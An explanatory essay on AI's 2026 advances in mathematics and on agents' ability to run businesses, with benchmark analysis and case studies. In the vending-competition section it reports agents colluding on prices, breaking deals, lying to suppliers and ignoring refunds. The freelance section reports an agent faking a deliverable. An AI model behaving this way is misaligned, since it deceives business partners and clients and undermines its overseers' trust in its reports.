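The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for settling whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must, under these equations, continue to do so. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it need not, because a suitable smooth force can make the fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI had found, if it held up.

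OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's method. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the institute's seven prize problems. They set a new internal model, which they describe as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Since nobody knew the answer, the researchers asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof.

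They also gave the agents some easier problems. One was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force. The result surprised the researchers, and they decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others.

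The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) on Navier–Stokes alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that the computing itself cost OpenAI closer to $1 million.

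Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would work 880,000 hours, as much as 440 people work in a year. Some of the suddenness therefore came from putting far more work into one problem than anyone had before. But the Euler proof took only about 5,000 agent hours, or two and a half years of one person's work, so the model could also make a striking discovery with much less work.

#### Who deserves the credit?

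The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the approach, called "forcing", in which an outside force drives the fluid towards breakdown. Their forces were rough, but Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about a year extending the approach to smooth forces with help from Claude and Codex. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for the Euler equations the day before OpenAI's announcement.

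Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about his and Alpöge's progress and then used the same method on the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denies that their work influenced the company's. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that Bubeck says the model solved the Euler problem in a totally different way. However, Howlett also reports that the model's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

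Outsiders can't settle this dispute, but even if OpenAI's account is right, the rumour was a valuable hint. Mathematicians can spend decades on a problem without knowing whether they can solve it, and OpenAI started work because it believed somebody had just solved two such problems. The agents still had to find the proof, but people had developed the approach and had good reason to think it was the right time to try.

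### More results in October and November

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same internal model. Many had Lean proofs, and the company warned that the rest could contain errors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three larger results that the company announced twenty days later.

The first was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about how little area a needle can sweep out as it turns. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI's model extended the proof to any number of dimensions. The second disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Clay Institute's problem requires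 proving that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

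According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November. So one laboratory's AI discovery apparently contributed to another's a few weeks later. Such a sequence can look like a sudden leap to outsiders, even though each discovery builds on the last.

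The same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the hypothesis that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people, with help from AI, soon found potential problems in Masullo's proof. If he can fix them, AI will have solved the most famous problem in mathematics only slightly before a person did. AI's proof would then be less of a break with human progress than it appears, though still a remarkable gain in speed.

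### What has been checked?

Lean checks every step of a proof and rejects any that doesn't follow, which makes checking a long proof far quicker than reading it. But Lean doesn't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the problem people care about. Somebody has to compare the two, so people can still be confused about what was proved.

The Riemann proof, about 17 million lines of Lean code, has had the most thorough checks. A day after it appeared, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement for Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved this exact statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized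 Riemann Hypothesis*, links to his own check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors.

Understanding the proof is much harder. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. That is still a lot to read, but if AI keeps shortening proofs at this rate, people may soon have one they can follow.

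Many mathematicians wanted the explanation more than the answer, because hardly anyone doubted that the hypothesis was true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago nonetheless defended Alpöge. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it in the traditional sense, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. That seems fair to Alpöge but a little unfair to Claude, because almost every book in such a library is nonsense, and finding the right one takes nearly as much skill as writing it.

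A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found in October that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a computer has checked the Lean proof but not the one in the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira also note that most people who refer to the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without an outside force. The Clay Institute's official wording allows either version, and on 11 September the institute said the problem "has apparently been settled".

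Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed the unforced version too, in a 79-page paper posted on the same day as the Riemann proof. That claim is much less secure. In late November the paper still depended on a numerical certificate that they hadn't released, and nobody outside the team had reported confirming the result.

OpenAI asked five physicists to judge the Yang–Mills result. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the Lean proof, about a million lines long, establishes the existence part of the problem. Mint reports that the 1,147-page written proof is still secret, and that the physicists "do not claim to fully understand" it.

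The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off", because there is no comparable earlier work to build on. His view suggests that AI's advantage so far is partly stamina, and that it is ideally suited to long, complicated programmes that one person couldn't finish. If AI proved the mass gap within the next year, that would be good evidence that it can also succeed without earlier work like Balaban's.

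### How far ahead of the trend?

FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, gives a rough measure of the pace. Its hardest group, Tier 4, has research-level problems whose answers are known to the people who set them. The best score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% ten months later, in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% four months after that, in September.

| Scale | Pace from July 2025 to May 2026 | Expected in September | Astra's lead |
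|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.3 points a month | 65% | 7.5 months |
| Log-odds | 0.29 a month | 74% | 9.2 months |

The log-odds scale uses ln(score ÷ (100% − score)). By either calculation, the last step put AI seven to nine months ahead of its earlier pace. That is more than ten times Astra's lead of a few weeks on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

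The exact figure is unreliable because the trend again rests on only two scores. If the May score was unusually low, the real lead is smaller. One problem also makes a large difference on the log-odds scale. Astra's score corresponds to 42 problems out of 43. With 41, its lead would have been under seven months, and with all 43 it would have been infinite.

The test also changed in June 2026, when Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A model that answers a faulty problem correctly may get no credit, so the earlier scores were probably too low. For example, if a fifth of the old problems were impossible to get right, the two earlier scores would have been about 6% and 60% on the rest. Astra's lead would then shrink to three months on a straight line and under seven months on the log-odds scale.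 The three scores also come from different systems, which may not have had the same tools or time to work on the problems.

#### A jump of more than a century

A much older metric, the share of Riemann zeros proved to lie on the critical line, gives a very different result. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of them do. The proven share then rose by roughly 0.19 points a year, to about 42% in 2020. At that rate it would have reached 43% by August 2026, when Claude's proof raised it to more than 66%. The difference of 23 points equals about 120 years of progress at the old rate, which AI Impacts would call a large jump. Three months later the Riemann hypothesis itself was proved, which raised the share to 100%.

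This metric is very narrow, and few people were working to raise it. A new method can greatly change one figure while broader ones hardly move, as with the record height of a structure or the speed of a short telegraph message. Still, mathematicians cared about this record, and a jump equal to a century of earlier progress is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one benchmark.

The best explanation is probably a threshold effect, made stronger by the ease of checking proofs. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten thousand independent attempts succeeds is about 1%. If a better model raises the chance per attempt to one in ten thousand, that figure rises to 63%. A test of single attempts would miss this difference, because both models would score about zero. Real agents share ideas, so their attempts aren't independent, but a small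 gain in ability can still make a big difference when a laboratory can run thousands of attempts.

It is also possible that the underlying ability jumped. OpenAI described its internal model's performance as a "step change", and the ECI's smooth trend comes from released models. OpenAI hasn't published enough comparable scores to show whether the internal model was off that trend. If the models behind these proofs turned out to be several years ahead of it, the threshold explanation would look much weaker.

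#### The problems AI didn't solve

People hear about the problems AI solves and seldom about the ones it tries and fails to solve. OpenAI's agents attempted all the open prize problems in September and solved one. AI has solved only a few of the 68 open Erdős problems that Epoch AI tracks. FrontierMath scores alone can mislead, because a model can score nearly 100% on hard problems with known answers and still fail at most problems that nobody has solved.

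Open problems also vary much more in difficulty than test questions do. Some may need one clever trick and others a whole new theory, and nobody knows beforehand which are which. We would therefore expect AI to solve a few at first and then more, including an occasional famous one surprisingly early. The low count in Epoch's set could rise quickly as a result.

The most famous problems are clearly being solved at a faster rate than before. People had solved one of the seven prize problems in 26 years. AI then helped to solve two, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, within 73 days of each other. If problems were still being solved independently of one another at the old rate, the chance of two solutions coming that close together at any point in another 26 years would be under 1%.

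The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus, a forecasting website, predicted a proof around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as late as July. He adds that many forecasters don't update their numbers often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Being nine years too late is a large error, but it doesn't show that progress jumped, because forecasters could have made the same error about a steady trend they hadn't followed closely.

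### Where nobody can check quickly

We should not expect the same progress in other fields, because few other sciences offer so many problems whose answers can be checked quickly and with certainty. TechSpot explains that laboratories can train models on mathematics and code through repeated attempts because a proof or a program either works or doesn't. According to The Next Web, the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, think this is why technology companies are drawn to mathematics.

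AI research is an intermediate case, since a computer can run an experiment in hours but can't decide whether it was worth running. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which they gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

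Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors might have been too harsh on answers that differed from their own, though they were also best placed to notice a weak experiment or an unsupported conclusion. The result fits the rest of the evidence well. The agents could do the parts of the work that a computer can test but fell short on the parts that need an expert's judgement. Even the newest of these models was well behind the best by the autumn, however, so newer ones might do better.

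A more disputed example comes from biology. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the group did much of the work, and Claude may have contributed more like a good colleague who joins a project late. Claude may still have helped, as Anthropic said, but the case doesn't show that AI can make a biological discovery by itself.

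The larger obstacle in laboratory science is time. Claude came up with over 600 ideas before it proved its result about the Riemann zeros, and could discard the bad ones by thinking about them. A chemist who had to test 600 ideas in three-month experiments, ten at a time, would need 15 years. A better model would suggest fewer bad ideas, and robots could run more experiments at once, but neither would shorten the individual experiments.

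This makes a sudden rise in useful inventions less likely than a sudden rise in theorems. AI could become much better at proposing drugs in a single year, but the approved drugs would arrive over the following decade. Fields that rely on simulation or calculation should advance sooner. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents, for example, produced results in theoretical fields, but in a laboratory field they could only propose experiments for others to carry out.

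### Solving a problem and choosing one

In most of these cases, people decided what to work on. They differed a lot in how much else they decided.

| Result | What people chose | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's multiplication method, 2025 | The problem and how to score an answer | The method |
| Riemann zeros, August 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis as a target | The partial result to aim for, and its proof |
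| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | The problem, the versions of it, and where to send the agents | The proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | The problem and the overall approach | Crucial steps beyond Alpöge's expertise |

The human share didn't shrink steadily. The most famous result, in November, depended more on an expert's choice of approach than the August one did. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, comparing Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison is apt if the jockey was necessary, but nobody knows whether Claude would have reached the proof without Alpöge, perhaps a few months later or at greater expense. Somebody could test this by giving the same model only the problem and a comparable budget, without access to anything written after 6 October.

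Solving a famous problem is weak evidence of an ability to choose important problems. People had spent 167 years establishing that the Riemann hypothesis matters, and the Clay Institute had offered a prize for solving it. A mathematician who starts a new field has no such guidance and has to guess which questions will be fruitful. Most inventors' work is closer to this, since nobody tells them exactly what product customers will want in five years.

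Claude did make a modest choice in the August result. The employee asked for a proof of the hypothesis, and Claude instead pursued a part of the problem where it could make progress. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents started with only a topic, so they had to find all their own questions, but the researchers hadn't yet reviewed enough of the output to say how much of it was new or important. That review matters because an agent could write many correct papers on unimportant questions and still be a poor innovator.

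Follow-up work would be a second, slower measure of how well AI chooses questions, besides blind ratings by experts. If other researchers were still building on the AI's questions after a few years, that would be strong evidence that it had chosen well.

If level 4 only requires AI to aid in invention, AI had reached it by 2025 at the latest. If the AI must make the discovery itself, it reached level 4 in mathematics during 2026. The August result is the clearest example, because the person who asked for it couldn't have supplied the mathematics. AI hasn't yet met this stricter standard in laboratory science. If an innovator must also be good at choosing its own problems, there is no convincing evidence that AI has reached level 4 in any field.

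## Whether agents are becoming able to run organizations

Much of the work of running a company is deciding which problem to tackle next and dealing with the consequences, so nobody can hand a company to an AI the way a mathematician can give it one famous problem and check the proof.

An AI could ruin a bakery with twelve employees by failing at the work of running it, even if it did every other task there well. Somebody has to decide whether to supply cafés or sell only to people who walk in, and to divide the work so that one person orders flour while another serves. The staff have to remember that the oven runs hot and that one hotel always pays late. They also have to deal with suppliers, inspectors and customers, who all want different things. And if a cake with nuts in it puts someone in hospital, somebody has to answer for that, perhaps in court.

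### Many good agents, or something more?

On one view of level 5, an AI-run organization needs only a lot of good agents and a way to coordinate them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe this in *From AGI to ASI* as one possible route from AGI to superintelligence. They suggest that AGI agents could combine into "group agents" such as fully automated corporations. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone, and a group of agents might do the same by giving each part of a problem to whichever agent is best at it. The agents could trade with each other at market prices, or one agent could plan for the rest.

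Central planning might work better for AI than for people. A human chief executive can't talk to 10,000 employees, so large firms have layers of managers who pass summaries up and instructions down. If each manager can supervise ten people, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four layers. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee itself, and that the workers could be copies of one model with the same aims.

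However, they leave open how much such copies would gain from working together. Human groups do well partly because their members know different things, whereas today's groups of agents benefit mostly from doing many things at once. Copying a manager that chooses stock badly would repeat its mistakes in every shop. The argument also starts from AGI, by which Genewein and colleagues mean a system about as able as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. If current agents fall short of that because they forget things or don't learn on the job, adding more of them may not help.

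On the other view, coordination and accountability are separate abilities that an agent can lack even if it is good at tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of economically valuable work and found the tasks too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. In such tasks, someone else has already found the client, agreed on a price and written down what the client wants. Axel Backlund co-founded Andon Labs, which puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. He has said that the agent running its San Francisco shop can do each of the shop's tasks, but that making a profit may take something more strategic.

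If good agents are enough to run an organization, AI-run businesses should do better as agents improve at ordinary tasks. If they aren't, task scores could rise for years while the businesses keep losing money.

OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is good evidence that very large groups of agents can work together. But few companies have a goal as clear as finding a proof, and none can run a program to check whether its strategy is correct.

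### A simulated year in business

In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built TheAgentCompany, an early test of agents inside a simulated software firm. It had 175 office tasks and simulated colleagues whom an agent could message. The best agent at first completed 24% of the tasks, and a later one completed about 30%. But the researchers chose the tasks, so the agents were doing assigned work rather than running the company.

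Epoch AI describes Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent can keep only about 69,000 tokens in view, so it has to write itself notes and reminders.

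Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, based on about $206 a day for 302 days. This figure is calculated, so a real person might do worse.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | $6,144 | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $5,940 | 9.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | $5,634 | 8.9% |
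| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 8.7% |

All of these models came out before the summer of 2026, so the best current model may do considerably better. The scores are too close together in time to extrapolate. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 followed eleven weeks later with a balance 46% higher. The best balance would reach $63,000 in late 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of dollars every eleven weeks, but in the spring of 2027 if it kept rising by the same percentage.

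Part of the gap may come from how much the agents write. According to the same summary, the test charges agents $100 per million tokens of output, and each run totals 60 to 100 million tokens. If those figures are right, an agent pays $6,000 to $10,000 a year for its output, about as much as it has left at the end. A model that made the same business decisions in half as many words would finish with $3,000 to $5,000 more.

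#### Competing machines

In another version of the test, several agents run competing machines, so an agent's balance depends on its rivals and can't be compared with the scores in the table. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a round with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

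Opus 5 earned much of its lead by behaving badly. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, it broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers about better offers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A co-founder of Andon Labs concluded that even the most advanced models still need human supervision when they run real businesses. Price-fixing is a crime in many countries, so a real company with this strategy might have spent its $11,182 on legal fees. A rising balance is therefore poor evidence that a model is getting better at running an organization, unless the test also deducts money for broken laws and lost customers.

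### From an office fridge to several cities

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tested an agent in a real shop in 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that in the first phase the agent lost money, had an identity crisis, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

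For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, including software for keeping track of customers. It also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. But people could still manipulate the agent, and it ran into legal problems.

This is the clearest improvement in any of the real-world trials. It is hard to say how much of it came from better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and the number of locations. The customers were mostly Anthropic staff, who had more reason than most people to buy from an AI.

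A kiosk at *The Wall Street Journal* did much worse, even though it had a second agent as chief executive. The agent running the kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, Futurism reports. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters systematically manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. Few customers would try so hard, but a shop open to the public has to cope with those who do. The second agent evidently didn't prevent these failures, which counts a little against the idea that coordination among agents will make up for their individual weaknesses.

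### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop on an expensive street in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude models. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna started with $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna advertised for staff, held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and arranged waste collection and an alarm system. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* also reports that Luna chose the products and set the prices. Two attendants looked after customers.

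Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' businesses as generally having a lead agent, other agents under it that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, and no human "decision-makers". People do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found them greeting customers and restocking shelves.

But people did make some of the decisions. A separate system alerts the lab's staff when a rule is broken, so that they can step in. They had to do so several times, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the employees themselves paid attention to it.

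#### Where the money went

etailment reports that after about five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, so it had spent a little under $60,000. But the rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 for five months, and the AI cost about another $20,000. That leaves less than $2,500 for all the stock and wages, which can't be right. Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills with other money, so the shop's real losses are almost certainly larger than the fall in its balance.

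Some of Luna's choices were poor. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and an employee said that many of the products came from Amazon, where customers could order them themselves. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that two weeks after opening, the store had a large number of candles and no price tags.

It is less clear that a person would have made a profit. If stock costs half of what it sells for, the shop needs $15,000 of sales a month to cover its rent, and it took in about $4,000. Many new shops with human owners fail too. A member of the project also told Axios that they weren't "pushing sales". A fair test would need a similar shop nearby with a human manager and the same budget.

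#### The employee who was late

Luna relied heavily on people the first time it dismissed an employee. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended "parting ways", and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

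LobsterBlog, a newsletter that cites a report in TIME, gives a less flattering version, in which Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after a human manager made clear that they wanted it. If so, the manager made the decision and Luna agreed with it.

Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other co-founder, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. A human boss would also have remembered writing the policy. One would expect this sort of failure if agents need continual learning to run a business for long. But better notes might have been enough to prevent it, since Luna found the problem once somebody told it to look.

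### A café in Stockholm

In mid-April Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, a café in Stockholm and $21,000. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a competent start. Mona, which then ran on Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, got permits for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives an enthusiastic account of the first two weeks.

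Mona was worse at daily ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited memory, which loses old orders once they no longer fit in the text it can process at once. By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, though some of that was setup costs.

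None of these mistakes closed the café. A business can survive buying too many napkins, whereas the calculation for long chains of steps assumes that one mistake ruins the whole task. Most mistakes cost a business some money, and it fails when its costs exceed its income for too long. An agent that halves its mistakes should therefore lose less money immediately, which makes gradual improvement in results more likely than the calculation suggests. The exceptions are rare mistakes that a business can't survive, such as serving food that poisons its customers.

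The café's results got worse over the following months. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. In its first weeks it took in about $200 a day, which ten customers would have to spend $20 each to match. By November Mona was using a newer model from OpenAI, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). Over the summer Mona had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food because some of it went unsold. People who came in for lunch then left without buying anything, and Mona had no way to count them as it could count the food thrown away.

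Curiosity probably brought in many of the café's first customers, and novelty wears off whoever is in charge. The decline in sales therefore doesn't show that newer models are worse at running cafés, and one business's sales over time are a poor measure of its AI's ability.

#### The cost of the AI

On many days, Mona's AI costs at least as much as the café takes in, and Luna's AI has cost about as much as its shop's total sales. Falling computing costs may remove this obstacle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs Luna's shop $4,000 a month now would cost $1,000 a month in a year and $250 in two.

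A business that loses money only because of its AI bill could therefore become profitable suddenly, without any gain in the AI's ability, but neither of these businesses is in that position. Luna's shop took in about $4,000 a month, so it couldn't have paid its rent even if the AI had been free.

### Freelance work

Freelance jobs give a cleaner measure of something narrower. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects took professionals over 6,000 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers. Scale AI, which helped create the index, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

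When the index came out, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, or six. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded at 15.8%, or about 38, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If the logarithm of the odds of success kept rising at the same rate, agents would succeed at half the projects around the start of 2027.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In the later round, agents could use ordinary desktop programs and had up to 24 hours for each project. Fable 5 also had $150 to spend on each project, three times the usual amount. A second agent checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until it approved the work or the money ran out. Running an older model under the same conditions would show how much each change contributed.

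Adding the second agent creates a very small organization, with one worker and one inspector. The Center for AI Safety found that this arrangement improved the results, which supports the view that coordination can get more out of existing agents.

But agents are still unreliable inspectors. When the center tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own 3D model. A judge had to open the model and look at it to catch the fake, and an AI judge that can't operate the software well won't do that. A company that left quality control to such a judge would send clients a lot of work they'd refuse to pay for.

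The index also casts doubt on forecasting level 5 by extending METR's trend to 200,000 hours, a year's work for 100 people. That method makes sense only if length is a large part of what makes work difficult, which seems true of software. But on the index's wider mix of work, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, and perhaps slightly better. Length also doesn't seem to explain much of the difficulty of the written tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied.

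High scores on freelance projects don't yet carry over to management. In July, while Luna was running on Fable 5, an employee wrote that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. According to News Anyway, Luna recorded this as "no issue". One lenient response is weak evidence, but it is consistent with running a shop taking something that freelance projects don't test.

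### Software projects run by agents

Groups of agents have done their most impressive work in software. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that hundreds of agents had worked for about a week on a new web browser and written over a million lines of code. The first programmers to try the code had trouble getting it to compile, so the number of lines is weak evidence of how good the browser was.

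How Cursor organized the agents is more relevant to level 5. At first it gave them all equal status and let them claim tasks from a shared file. Twenty agents then got about as much done as two or three, because they held on to tasks too long. They also avoided difficult work in favour of small, safe changes. Cursor had more success when it made some agents planners and others workers. This suggests that a group of agents needs a good structure as well as good members, but that people can supply the structure without waiting for a better model. Here, engineers noticed the problem and redesigned the group. An AI that could do that itself would be much closer to running an organization.

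A later project produced a more useful result. Agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Genewein and colleagues put Bun at about 500,000 lines of code, which works out to over 45,000 lines a day. The engineer can't have read most of that and must have relied heavily on automatic tests.

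A translation like this comes with an almost perfect set of instructions, because the new version has to do whatever the old one did. Nobody had to find out what users wanted or decide which features to drop. The same agents might have struggled to decide whether Bun was worth translating, which is the kind of decision a company's managers make.

### What large firms report

Large firms are adopting agents quickly, but so far without much visible effect on profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

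The gap may exist because firms often spend money on a new tool before they earn anything from it, or because they haven't yet reorganized the work around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Agents may also save time on tasks that weren't holding the firm back. None of these explanations requires that agents lack some ability, so the survey doesn't help much in choosing between the two views of level 5. It is evidence that firms can use many agents without becoming much more profitable. The firms in it are still managed by humans, and an agent that answers customers' emails doesn't bring a company much closer to running without human directors.

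### Is there a slope yet?

None of these records is long enough to establish a trend, let alone a break in one. The Vending-Bench 2 scores in the table cover only about half a year. The Remote Labor Index covers eight months, and its conditions changed during that time. Project Vend improved, but several things changed at once. The shop and the café are single businesses with nothing to compare them with.

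The Remote Labor Index comes closest. Its scores rose sixfold, which is probably too much for better working conditions alone to explain. The intermediate scores of 4.2%, 6.3% and 8.3% make the rise look more like fast progress than one leap. But the last step, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, nearly doubled the score, and a tripled budget may explain much of that gain.

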